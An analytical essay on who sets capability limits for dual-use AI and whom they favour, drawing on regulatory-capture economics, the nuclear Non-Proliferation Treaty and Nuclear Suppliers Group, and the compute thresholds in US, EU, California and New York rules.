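# Who sets the limits on dual-use AI, and whom the limits favour

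## How a limit on AI capability can favour those already ahead

A capability-based restriction on artificial intelligence (AI) limits the building, release or use of an AI system based on what the system can do, or on some measurable proxy for that. These restrictions usually target dual-use systems, which serve both beneficial and harmful ends, or both civilian and military ones. For example, a model that finds flaws in software helps both the engineer who wants to repair them and the intruder who wants to exploit them. Governments write some of these restrictions into law, and companies impose others on their own products. Someone has to decide which capabilities count, how to measure them and where to set the limit. That limit may protect the public, but it can easily also protect incumbents, the firms or countries that already lead when the rule arrives.

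Restrictions can apply at different points in the life of an AI system. A limit on building stops a developer from training a model or sets conditions on the training, such as removing certain material from the data so that the model performs badly at a harmful task. A limit on release determines whether a developer may release a finished model, and in what form. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public, and its developer cannot recall it. A closed model stays on the servers of its developer or of licensed hosts, and people can use it only through a service. Limits on access and use determine who may use that service and for what. For example, developers may need to let only vetted researchers use systems that can identify new pathogens, according to an article in Lawfare.

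Who loses from a limit depends on where it applies. A limit on building restricts developers, while a limit on access shuts out users who fail the vetting or never get the chance to apply. When a developer withholds a model's parameters, the people who lose most are those who would have built on them but can't train such a model themselves, including most of the world outside a few countries.

### Why rules rely on stand-ins for capability

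It is hard to write a test for a dangerous ability that a rule could rely on. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) observes that people struggle to foresee what large general-purpose models can do, so no assessment before release will be complete. A model that doesn't show an ability in a test may show it after a user finds a better way of asking. Some rules also have to apply before training begins, when there is no model to test. The harm in an answer also often depends on who receives it. In the paper's example, a question about the most effective ways to hack a particular network could come from a criminal or from the professional whose job is to defend it.

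Rule-makers therefore use a measurable proxy for capability. The best-known is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, expressed in floating-point operations (FLOP). A developer can estimate it in advance, and larger training runs have generally produced more capable models. American and European law both contain compute thresholds, values above which a rule applies. These thresholds are aimed at frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time.

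Part of the appeal of a single numerical limit is that it is convenient for the regulator. The economist Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission, wrote in the 1983 essay *Bootleggers and Baptists* that officials no longer seemed irrational once one asked which costs they were minimising. Simple, uniform rules give officials fewer chances to make mistakes and are cheaper to enforce. Regulators therefore have reason to prefer a single number, whether or not it tracks the danger.

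A proxy such as compute sometimes does not track dangerous capability at all. In 2021 two researchers reversed the setting that penalised toxicity in MegaSyn, a program that proposes molecules for new medicines. As Anderljung and Hazell recount, the altered program ran for a few hours on a 2015 MacBook and listed more than 40,000 toxins, some with a predicted lethality above that of the nerve agent VX. No plausible compute threshold would have covered the program. A proxy can also cover a large model with no unusual capacity for harm. Whether or not a proxy is accurate, the choice of proxy determines which developers the limit covers.

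### When a limit on capability is warranted

In making the case for restricting AI capabilities, Anderljung and Hazell acknowledge that it is usually better to act later in what they call the "Misuse Chain", in which someone acquires the means to do harm and misuses them, and the harm then spreads until others respond. Police and courts mostly act late in this chain, when they can see what a person did and what resulted. A restriction on capability applies before anyone has done anything, so it is blunter. In their example, filters on image generators might refuse any request containing the words "breast stroke" but allow one for a horse lying in a puddle of red liquid.

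They argue that restricting a capability, though blunt, is worthwhile when later measures do not suffice, the potential harm is large, and the restriction would do little damage to legitimate use. With chemical weapons, for example, defence is difficult because an attack could come anywhere, and punishment after a mass poisoning comes too late for the victims. A developer could instead keep a drug-discovery model behind a service that withholds compounds above some level of toxicity, admit approved researchers working on antidotes, and log who received what. Rogue users might still train their own model, but fewer people would be able to.

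Anderljung and Hazell put the balance into a formula, which they call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. It multiplies a value ratio by a targetedness ratio:

value ratio = (number of misuses × average harm) ÷ (number of uses × average benefit)

targetedness ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of legitimate uses caught) × (effect on a caught misuse ÷ effect on a caught use)

A product above 1 means that the measure prevents more harm than it destroys benefit. (The paper's verbal definition of targetedness inverts the fraction, but its equation fits the argument.) An OpenAI detector of AI-written text that the paper cites had a true positive rate of 26% and a false positive rate of 9%. A filter that recognised misuse at those rates and blocked everything it flagged would have a targetedness of about 2.9, so it would be worth having only if the total harm from misuse exceeded roughly 35% of the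 total benefit from use. That condition is hard to meet for ordinary nuisances, but a handful of misuses might meet it if the capability could kill thousands of people.

This is a serious argument, and the later objections about who profits do not refute it. But the formula adds up harms and benefits across society without accounting for who loses the benefits. A measure could pass easily even if every lost use belonged to small firms, university laboratories or foreigners, and the largest developers gained customers from it. Anderljung and Hazell themselves recognise one such loss: academics shut out of leading models can no longer scrutinise them, so everyone else knows less about the risks.

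### How rules come to serve incumbents

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler proposed that, as a rule, industries acquire regulation for their own benefit. The state has a power to coerce that firms lack, and an industry can use that power to its advantage. It benefits less from cash subsidies, which every newcomer can share, than from control over entry, which keeps the gains among existing firms. Stigler noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not allowed a single new trunk line to start since the board's creation in 1938. Voters tolerate such arrangements because each of them loses too little to make it worth finding out, while the industry stands to gain enough to pay for a campaign.

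One of Stigler's cases comes close to a modern capability threshold. By the early 1930s every American state limited the size and weight of trucks, which were taking short-haul freight from the railways. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across the country, limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks, where the roads were good, and where rail hauls were long, which made trucks less of a threat to the railways. These factors accounted for about half of the variation between states in the limits on four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel ones. Road quality was a matter of public interest, because heavy trucks damage weak surfaces. The limits therefore reflected the interests of railways, farmers and taxpayers, and nobody could have told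 from a state's limit alone which had mattered most there.

Economists now call this regulatory capture, meaning the shaping of rules or regulators to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase in his article. His claim was too strong. An otherwise appreciative essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses, singling out the words "as a rule". Stigler's own data on occupational licensing gave the claim only patchy support, with more than half of the coefficients statistically insignificant. The article still gives a reason to expect capture where gains are concentrated and losses are thinly spread, but it does not establish capture as a general law of politics.

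*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) explains how a firm can profit from a rule that costs it money. A large company that tries to ruin competitors by cutting prices loses money at once in the hope of profits later. If it can raise their costs instead, they cut their output, and the large company can immediately raise its price or market share, even if they stay in business. Salop and Scheffman say a mandatory product standard may shut rivals out at almost no cost to the dominant firm.

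*A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation*, a follow-up by Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz (1984), states the exact condition: a group of producers gains from a stricter rule if the market price rises by more than the group's own average cost does. In an invented example, a rule adds $1 to an incumbent's cost per subscription and $4 to its rivals' cost, and the price rises by $2. The incumbent then earns an extra dollar on every subscription it keeps, even though its executives can truthfully complain that compliance is expensive.

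Regulators also depend on the companies they regulate for knowledge. Anderljung and Hazell describe developers as in a privileged position to assess their own models before release, and count on them to share the results. The R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, warns that legislators who rely on industry experts may adopt legal categories that shift compliance costs onto firms that were not consulted. This can happen without bribery. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) lists unequal expertise, the movement of staff between agencies and companies, and the power to set the agenda as ordinary channels of regulatory capture.

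Yandle explained why such rules can look, and partly be, high-minded. Yandle's title refers to American towns where Baptists campaigned for laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays, and bootleggers supported the same laws because they sold illegal alcohol while the bars were shut. The Baptists supplied a public reason for laws that also served the bootleggers' private interest. R Street compares advocates of AI safety to the Baptists, while granting that many of them are undoubtedly sincere. The analogy is useful only up to a point, because a bootlegger profits only when the law fails and people go on drinking, whereas a leading AI company might gain from a safety rule that works exactly as its sincere supporters hoped. The fact that a company stands to gain from a rule is therefore little evidence of whether the rule's sincere supporters are right.

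Once a rule exists, the firms it protects have reason to defend it. This is one source of lock-in, in which an early advantage persists because rules or investments make it hard to reverse. Yandle expected reform to be rare, since a regulation usually results from a hard-won political bargain and repealing it would burden someone. Salop and Scheffman add that a firm can often make a strategy of raising rivals' costs irreversible, which makes it more threatening to those rivals. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, sees the greatest danger of lock-in with young technologies, because legislators fix early designs in law and the procedures for changing a regulation are so cumbersome that agencies avoid revisiting it.

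Dickinson would rather rely mostly on courts applying the general law of fraud, injury and contract. This would treat large and small firms alike, but courts mostly act after the injury, which makes Anderljung and Hazell's chemical example the hardest case for this approach. Waiting can also cause lock-in. Carvão and colleagues cite the Collingridge dilemma, in which people can steer a technology early on but do not yet know its effects, and by the time they do, it is entrenched and hard to change. The protection that rules give established firms does not last forever. Yandle gives the example of AT&T's telephone monopoly, which microwave and satellite links undermined until the old rules were holding back the company they had protected.

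### Why AI safety rules may be especially exposed

Metcalf (2025), in *AI safety and regulatory capture*, argues that AI safety has "enormous potential" for capture and that few writers have examined the danger in detail. Metcalf is concerned with the use of economic or political power to turn regulation into unjust enrichment, and mainly urges caution in a field where researchers, politicians and the public all support safety rules.

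Several of the mechanisms above seem unusually strong in AI. Developers know far more about their models than officials do, and some of the evidence about dangerous capabilities is too dangerous to publish. Stigler conjectured that a more concentrated industry can put more resources into a campaign for legislation, and few industries have so few companies making frontier products. R Street adds that entrepreneurs who have not yet entered the market cannot organise to defend their interests there. Anderljung and Hazell note that measures against misuse often work best when few people know the details, as with speed cameras. This is probably true of AI filters too, but secrecy also makes it hard for a rival or a foreign government to challenge a limit it suspects is unfair.

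However, R Street itself describes the generative AI market as contestable, with the technical lead passing among five or six companies, another ten close behind, and quality-adjusted prices down by about 80% since 2023. Under those conditions, no company has locked in much of an advantage. R Street argues that this competition gives firms a motive for regulatory capture, since those under pressure may seek protection from the state. That is possible, but by this reasoning both weak and strong competition would be grounds for suspicion.

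Capture does not always produce stricter rules. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts on AI policy, who worried mainly that industry influence would lead to weak regulation, no regulation, or rules that favoured some policy goals over others. Experts named agenda-setting as a channel of influence in 15 of the interviews, advocacy in 13 and information management in nine. These figures reflect the judgements of a small group and do not measure influence itself. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, by the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, reports 249 cases that fit known patterns of corporate capture in 100 articles about the negotiation of the European Union's AI Act and three international AI summits. The count shows how often such conduct appears in those articles, but not how the rules would have turned out without it. What a company wants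 depends on how a rule would affect it and its competitors, and both studies are hard to reconcile with the simpler view that large companies want heavy regulation and small ones suffer from it.

### A compliance cost, worked through

Whether a limit favours large firms depends on its design, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose every developer of a covered model, whatever its size, must spend $5 million a year on testing, security and legal work. That is 10% of revenue for a firm with annual revenue of $50 million, but 0.1% for a firm with $5 billion. If legislators exempted every firm with revenue below $500 million, the smaller firm would not have to spend the $5 million, while the larger one still would.

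| Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue, no exemption | Cost as a share of revenue, firms below $500 million exempt |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 10% | 0% |
| $501 million | about 1% | about 1% |
| $5 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% |

With the exemption, the small firm pays nothing and the giant still pays its $5 million, so the rule now slightly favours the small firm it used to handicap. The firm that has just outgrown the exemption now bears the heaviest burden relative to revenue, paying about ten times as large a share as the giant does.

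A burden on a small firm does not automatically benefit a large one. The $5 million is a fixed cost, so it does not change what it costs to serve one more customer, and in the analysis by Salop and colleagues, marginal costs move the market price. A fixed cost helps the incumbent mainly by leading rivals to leave or never start. If both firms earned a profit of 8% of revenue before the rule, then without the exemption the small firm's $4 million profit becomes a $1 million loss and it closes. If the giant picks up all of the small firm's customers at the same margin, it gains $4 million, which does not cover its own $5 million bill. It comes out ahead only if a second such rival also closes, or if weaker competition lets it charge more. Meeting one of these conditions is not hard in an industry with dozens of hopeful entrants.

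Some limits favour small firms, which have more influence in politics than in the market. When the United States allotted quotas for imported oil in 1959, Stigler reports, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input, while the largest received 3.8%.

Exempting small firms from limits on AI may reduce safety, however. The exemption is based on what a firm can afford, although the reason for restricting a capability is what the system can do. MegaSyn needed two people and an old laptop. If a company with $40 million in revenue develops a dangerous capability, the exemption frees it from the rule meant to restrict that capability. Revenue is also a poor measure of what AI laboratories can afford, because they can raise billions from investors before they sell anything. Legislators could instead apply the rule to small firms and pay for their testing with public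 funds or a levy proportional to revenue. This would preserve the protection and remove most of the small firms' disadvantage.

### What a firm's gain does and does not prove

A leading AI company's support for a restriction it stands to profit from does not discredit the restriction, though its rivals will say it does. Salop and colleagues explained in 1984 that a regulation can raise both the welfare of consumers and the profits of some producers. Their examples include environmental law and the requirement that drugs be safe and effective. Drug trials are expensive and surely keep some small manufacturers out of the market, but they also keep out drugs that do not work. Self-interest and market failure, meaning a harm that private incentives leave uncorrected, can therefore both explain the same rule. Almost any rule that benefits consumers will also shift profits between firms.

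A firm's gain from a rule is still a reason to look hard at the rule's design, as Stigler's discussion of the oil quotas shows. The quotas' official purpose was national defence, but Stigler argued that a tariff would have served that purpose more cheaply, because the treasury would have kept the extra profit instead of the refiners. The test is to compare the actual rule with another that would protect the public equally well. If a less exclusive design would work as well and policymakers passed it over, there is some reason to suspect that the rule serves private interests. If every effective design would favour the same company, its profit is a side effect that the public may have to accept, or may want to tax. Salop and colleagues add that if a rule could not plausibly raise rivals' costs and bring monopoly profits, one can discard self-interest as an explanation, though this does not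 show that the rule does any good.

R Street proposes leaving more to private governance, such as insurers and voluntary standards bodies, arguing that a provider whose assurances prove worthless will lose its customers. That argument holds for harms that customers suffer, but most victims of a cyberattack or a new toxin are not customers of the firm whose model helped to make it, so they cannot punish the firm by leaving it.

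Motives are hard to establish from outside, and arguments about them seldom end. The design of a limit and the way it came about are easier to examine, with five questions:

- Who chose the line? A legislature, a security agency and a company's own executives have different knowledge and answer to different people.
- Who was consulted? Companies with policy staff usually get a hearing. Future entrants do not, and neither do rule-takers, the countries that live under rules made by others without a real part in writing them.
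- Who pays? The answer includes users who lose access as well as developers who bear the cost of compliance.
- Who is exempt? An exemption may shelter the weak, as it did the firm with $50 million in revenue, or it may shelter those who already had the capability when the rule began.
- Who can contest it? An outsider needs to know where the line is and why, and needs some body with the power to move it.

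## The nuclear treaty that fixed countries' status by date

The best-known international limit on a dual-use technology is the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, which entered into force in 1970 and now has 191 parties. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries had done so: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Every other country counts as a non-nuclear-weapon state, even if it has built a bomb since.

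| Matter | Nuclear-weapon states | Non-nuclear-weapon states |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons (Articles I and II) | May keep theirs, but must not transfer them or help others acquire them | Must not make, receive or otherwise acquire them |
| Inspection (Article III) | No duty to accept it | Must accept it for all nuclear material in peaceful use |
| Civilian technology (Article IV) | A right to it, and a duty to share it if able | The same right and duty |
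| Disarmament (Article VI) | Must negotiate in good faith | The same duty |
| Amendments (Article VIII) | Each can veto | Can veto only while on the governing board of the nuclear inspectorate |

Most countries agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons in exchange for civilian technology and a promise of disarmament. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks their compliance through safeguards, which are accounts and site visits used to detect whether anyone has diverted civilian material to weapons. But Article VI, which contains the disarmament promise, set no deadline and gave nobody the job of judging progress.

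There is a good argument for the seemingly arbitrary date. If any country that exploded a device became a nuclear-weapon state, the rule would reward testing. Because the date had already passed when the treaty opened for signature, no country could gain that status by testing afterwards. The drawback is that the date fixes the ranking of 1967, so no later conduct can earn a country the higher status. Any of the five nuclear-weapon states can also veto a change to the date. The treaty required its parties to decide by majority, after 25 years, whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. In 1995 they chose to extend it indefinitely, and so gave up the leverage that a fixed term might have offered them.

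The United States and the Soviet Union wrote the joint draft of the treaty. In 1965 India and seven other states outside the Cold War blocs proposed five principles, including an acceptable balance of obligations, and the UN General Assembly adopted them as the basis for negotiation. According to *NPT@50*, a study by the Indian defence institute IDSA, this did little to restrain the superpowers' drafting. The Assembly endorsed the treaty in June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. In the roll call that the IAEA printed with the treaty, 15 of the 25 countries that voted against it or abstained were African.

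### The suppliers write a list

Article III lets parties export nuclear material and specially designed equipment to non-nuclear-weapon states only under safeguards. Fifteen actual or potential suppliers met informally in Vienna between 1971 and 1974 to decide which equipment this covered (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). They produced a "trigger list" of goods whose export requires safeguards. The list did not cover technology as such. France, a major exporter that had refused to sign the treaty, did not take part.

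In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device. It had produced the plutonium with a reactor sold by Canada and heavy water from the United States. The Arms Control Association's *NSG, Congress Approve Nuclear Trade with India* describes the test as a breach of India's promises to use both countries' supplies only for peaceful purposes. India called the explosion peaceful and denies breaking any agreement.

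*Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (National Security Archive, 2014) describes the American response. Advisers offered Kissinger, then secretary of state, a choice between a large public conference and a "low visibility" meeting of the most advanced nuclear industrial states. He chose the small meeting. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) began in London in 1975 without any countries that only bought nuclear technology. Its seven members were the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan.

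French officials feared joining what others would see as a "cartel" of nuclear haves, and they asked for decisions by consensus, confidential meetings and no interference with contracts already signed. Kissinger agreed, because West Germany and Japan were unlikely to join without France, and because a supplier outside the group could sell whatever the members withheld. France, which had rejected the treaty, thus helped write the rules for enforcing it, while most of the countries in the treaty did not.

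The seven finished their guidelines in November 1975. The guidelines kept the earlier trigger list and added technology for enrichment and reprocessing, which can produce either reactor fuel or bomb material, including the know-how for running a centrifuge plant. They were not binding under international law, so each government applied them for itself. The list did not cover dual-use goods, and in 1978–79 British officials found the network of the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan trying to buy inverters, electrical devices that centrifuges need.

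Seven more industrial states joined in 1976, and two years later the IAEA published the guidelines, partly to calm Third World fears of a "secret cartel". The fears had some basis, because Washington wanted to stay ahead as well as prevent nuclear war. A State Department paper of 1974 gave the danger of nuclear war as the main reason to stop proliferation, but also warned that new nuclear powers would feel more independent and American influence would shrink. Another paper assumed that France would want to protect its investment in enrichment plants.

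### The exemption for India

In 1992 the group barred most nuclear trade with any non-nuclear-weapon state that did not open all its nuclear facilities to inspection. India could not comply without exposing its weapons programme. The rule effectively shut India out of the world nuclear market until 2008, when the United States persuaded the group to grant it a waiver.

Members proposed more than 50 amendments to the American draft in August 2008, but the Carnegie Endowment (2008) found only about a dozen changes in the final text, all superficial. Six governments, including Austria, Ireland and New Zealand, led calls to end trade with India if it tested again and to ban sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology to it. India demanded a "clean" exemption. According to the arms control analyst Lewis (2008), China apparently resisted too, in private, until President Bush approached President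 Hu Jintao directly. The 45 members consented on 6 September. One diplomat told Reuters that many members felt the Americans had pressured them into it.

IAEA's *INFCIRC/734* (2008) contains the Nuclear Suppliers Group's terms for nuclear trade with India. India undertook to separate its civilian and military nuclear sites, put the civilian ones under safeguards, follow the group's export rules and continue its voluntary moratorium on testing. Members could sell to the safeguarded sites, while the weapons programme stayed closed to inspectors. The group's chair would consult India about changes to the guidelines, but India had no vote on them.

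The waiver does not automatically end trade if India tests again, but the members must meet if any of them thinks circumstances require consultations. The Arms Control Association points out that the group decides by consensus, so a single member could block a cut-off. The same rule allowed any of the 45 members to refuse the exemption in the first place.

The treaty's cutoff date never changed, and India is still legally a non-nuclear-weapon state. But a much smaller body, where American pressure counted for more, changed the consequences of that status. When a rule is almost impossible to amend, the power to waive it can matter more than the power to write it. The countries that had joined the treaty and opened all their sites to inspection got nothing extra for doing so. The motive was partly commercial, as the Bush administration urged Congress to move quickly so that American companies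 could compete for Indian contracts.

The waiver did not make India a member of the group. India applied in 2016, but support from a majority of members, including the United States, Russia, France and Britain, has not been enough, according to CAPSS (2026), an Indian defence think tank. Practical access also came slowly. Australia agreed to sell India uranium only in July 2026 (Dutta, 2026, *Australia Finally Agrees to Sell Uranium to India After 12 Years*). India created some of the obstacles itself. Its 2010 law on liability for nuclear accidents was one of the barriers to foreign investment until its repeal in December 2025, according to India Gazette's *India needs green bonds, blended finance and export credit support*.

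### India's objection in its own terms

During the treaty negotiations, the United States proposed to ban other countries from having peaceful nuclear explosives and to sell them explosion services instead. India's delegate called this "atomic apartheid". India objected that the draft put no limit on the arsenals of the five nuclear-weapon states and required inspections only in other countries.

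Jaswant Singh, then an adviser to the prime minister, made the fullest statement of the case in *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (1998), after India's tests of May 1998. If deterrence works in the West, he asked, "by what reasoning will it not work in India?" He added that countries from Vancouver to Vladivostok lived under the protection of somebody's nuclear weapons. Africa and southern Asia did not, so renouncing nuclear weapons was a greater sacrifice for them. As foreign minister, Singh told parliament in *Indian Statement on the NPT* (2000) that the five nuclear powers recognised by the treaty had turned a special responsibility to disarm into a "permanent special right" to keep their weapons. India still holds this position. *India's Explanation of Vote* (Permanent Mission of India to the UN, 2025) calls the country a nuclear-weapon state and denies that this is "a status for others to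 grant".

India's motives for rejecting the treaty were more selfish than its speeches suggested. The archival papers in IDSA's study show that officials had decided to reject it before the final draft reached negotiators, and that they wanted to keep the option of building weapons. They told their delegates to vote for stronger disarmament clauses and then call them insufficient. *India and the NPT* (Weiss 2010) likewise describes a dual strategy of building weapons while condemning the regime as discriminatory. This damages India's claim to have spoken for the excluded. Its objection to the treaty still stands, because a government with selfish motives can describe an unequal treaty accurately, just as a company that profits from a safety rule may be right about the danger.

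Singh's case is weaker when applied to other countries. If India may have the bomb because others do, so may Pakistan, which tested its own two weeks after India, and so may any country with a nuclear-armed neighbour. Singh's answer was that the world should choose between universal disarmament and equal security for all. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states have not offered universal disarmament, and equal security could mean dozens of arsenals.

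### Whether the unequal rule made people safer

Defenders of the treaty can concede that it is unfair, because a country without nuclear weapons may still reasonably prefer it to an arms race open to every country. President Kennedy feared that there would be 15, 20 or 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s. In January 2026 there were nine, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *South Asia and the Future of Nuclear Nonproliferation* argues that having more nuclear powers would make it much harder to keep the weapons from terrorists. A country without the bomb also gains if inspectors can show that its neighbours have none either.

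Factors other than the treaty may also explain why so few countries have nuclear weapons. Bombs are expensive, and many countries that could have built them had American or Soviet protection. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea joined and later left, so the treaty did least to restrain the countries that most wanted a bomb. It probably still helped, because inspections gave governments less reason to build weapons just in case their rivals were doing so. *No Consensus, Again* (Bandarra, 2026) credits the treaty with a central role in preventing proliferation and finds progress on disarmament far harder to achieve.

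The disarmament record is poor. Russia and the United States have dismantled many retired warheads since the Cold War, but SIPRI estimates that 12,187 warheads remained worldwide in January 2026 and expects the long decline to reverse. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired that February. In May, the NPT review conference became the third in a row to end without an agreed document. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the five recognised nuclear-weapon states disagreed about much else but worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (United Nations, 2026) lists among the lost wording the principle that indefinite extension of the treaty does not imply indefinite possession of the weapons, an outcome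 close to what India had predicted.

The record on civilian technology is more mixed. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) says its controls support the right to peaceful nuclear technology by giving governments and industry predictability and confidence. This argument has some merit, since few companies would sell reactors to a buyer they expected to make bombs. But the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) at a Glance* explains that suppliers apply their restrictions to all states, including those that joined the treaty and accepted inspection. A country that complies with the treaty may therefore be unable to buy an enrichment plant, despite its "inalienable right" to nuclear energy under Article IV.

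### How far the model fits AI

In May 2023 three leaders of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, proposed a body like the IAEA that could inspect the most powerful AI projects, those above a threshold of capability or computing power. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, spoke favourably of the idea the following month. An opinion article in Geopolitical Monitor in June 2026 also used nuclear safeguards as a model for AI, while conceding that limits on dual-use technology are arguably "arduous and unfair". These proposals include inspections but not the treaty's two classes of country, though someone would still have to set the threshold for inspection.

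Nuclear inspection can work because a bomb needs kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which only specialised plants can make. If some goes missing, inspectors may find the gap in the accounts. A trained AI model is a file that a thief can copy while leaving the original in place, so no inventory would reveal the loss. The closest thing in AI to fissile material is the advanced chip. Inspectors could count chips, and large data centres are hard to hide, so it might be possible to verify a limit on big training runs. Counting chips and finding data centres would do much less to control existing models, since running a model takes far less hardware than training it. The nuclear regime struggled most with know-how and with ordinary goods such as Khan's inverters, and AI development depends heavily on both.

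Governments can bind private AI companies through national law, as they do with reactor builders, which makes private ownership less of an obstacle to a treaty. But private ownership does make a ranking by country cruder, because a treaty that privileged the United States would benefit a careless American start-up and exclude a careful Brazilian laboratory. The number of users matters more. Geopolitical Monitor points out that a small, specialised group uses nuclear technology, whereas almost everybody uses AI. Inspectors could not watch all those users, and a country shut out of advanced AI would lose something useful in nearly every office, school and clinic.

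The cutoff date is the hardest feature of the nuclear treaty to apply to AI. A nuclear explosion is a discrete event that other countries can usually detect, and a bomb from 1966 would still destroy a city today. No comparable event marks the arrival of a dangerous AI model, and a level of ability that only the leaders have one year may be cheap and common soon afterwards. If a treaty exempted the countries that had reached some level by the end of 2026 and barred all others from reaching it, within a few years it would forbid most of the world to build what had become ordinary software, while the exempt countries moved on to far more capable systems.

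An AI agreement would therefore need a limit that someone keeps revising, so the suppliers' list is a closer precedent than the treaty's fixed date. The suppliers could revise their list because they were few and met in private, which also gave the countries that depended on them little chance to object. An AI agreement could publish its criteria from the start and let importing countries vote on revisions, but the revisions would then probably lag behind the technology.

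## Computing-power thresholds in American and European law

Legislators in the United States and Europe have mostly defined frontier models by training compute, with a threshold of either 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations. These thresholds are easier to change than the cutoff date in the nuclear treaty, and each rule gave someone the power to change them. They have hardly changed since 2023, although companies have greatly changed how they build models.

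### Where the numbers came from

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the federal government about any dual-use model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including how they protected it and how it performed in safety tests. A lower threshold of 10²³ operations applied to models trained mainly on biological sequences. The order gave no reason for either figure. No model then known had reached 10²⁶, so the rule burdened nobody at first and would have affected the companies that trained the next, larger generation. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, explains that the figures were provisional and that the Secretary of Commerce was to replace them. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished a permanent rule. The federal order of June 2026 relies on a secret capability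 benchmark.

California's legislature used the same figure in SB 1047, a 2024 bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, report that most supporters regarded 10²⁶ as a rough proxy for the generation of models after GPT-4. No research had found that models above that line were especially likely to cause a catastrophe. Critics objected that computing would get cheaper and the bill would eventually cover ordinary models, so legislators added a second condition, a training cost of at least $100 million. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, arguing that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

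Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law in September 2025. It kept the 10²⁶ threshold but replaced the cost condition with a revenue test. Every developer above the threshold must publish information about its new models and report critical safety incidents. Only those with annual revenue above $500 million, counting affiliates, must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, sponsored by Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes, originally covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models. Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 after the legislature's leaders agreed to amend it to follow California's law, including the $500 million revenue test.

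The change from spending to revenue matters for laboratories that have investors but few customers. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by the following spring without selling a product. A revenue test leaves out such a company until it has sales, though a spending test could cover it.

The European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act, in 2021, had no chapter on general-purpose models. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the Parliament and the member governments added one. The threshold of 10²⁵ came out of the final negotiations in late 2023. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it and have a copyright policy. A model above the threshold is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its provider must also evaluate and reduce the dangers and report serious incidents. According to the European Commission's *General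 Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models, which a handful of companies made and which cost tens of millions of euros to train.

| Rule | Trigger | Who can change it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order of 2023 | 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for biological models | Secretary of Commerce | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the Commission | The Commission, unless Parliament or the governments object | Enforceable since August 2026 |
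| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | State legislature, with yearly advice from a state department from 2027 | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue for the main duties | State legislature | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

When negotiators chose the European threshold, GPT-4 was already above it, but no European model was known to be. This suited France, which had joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for such models and whose leading AI company was the start-up Mistral. AIAL cite Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who became a Mistral shareholder and adviser, as an example of the revolving door between government and industry. But anyone who wanted to pick out the most advanced models of 2023 would have chosen a similar number, so, as with Stigler's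 truck limits, it is impossible to tell from the figure alone which interest mattered most.

### How to estimate a model's training compute

A common estimate for the models behind today's chatbots is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the small pieces of words it trains on. To predict a token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four more operations, for a total of about six per parameter for each token.

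A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, about the amount of text that Caputo gives for leading models, needs an estimated 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²), or 6.3 × 10²⁴, operations, which is below both thresholds. A model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens needs about 3.8 × 10²⁵, nearly four times the European threshold but well under half of the American one. These are the published sizes of two models from Meta's Llama 3 family, so Meta had duties in Europe for the larger model that it would not have had in California.

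A model trained on 15 trillion tokens crosses the European threshold at about 111 billion parameters and the American threshold at about 1.1 trillion. A smaller model can also cross a threshold with more training tokens. A 70-billion-parameter model would pass the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations at about 24 trillion tokens.

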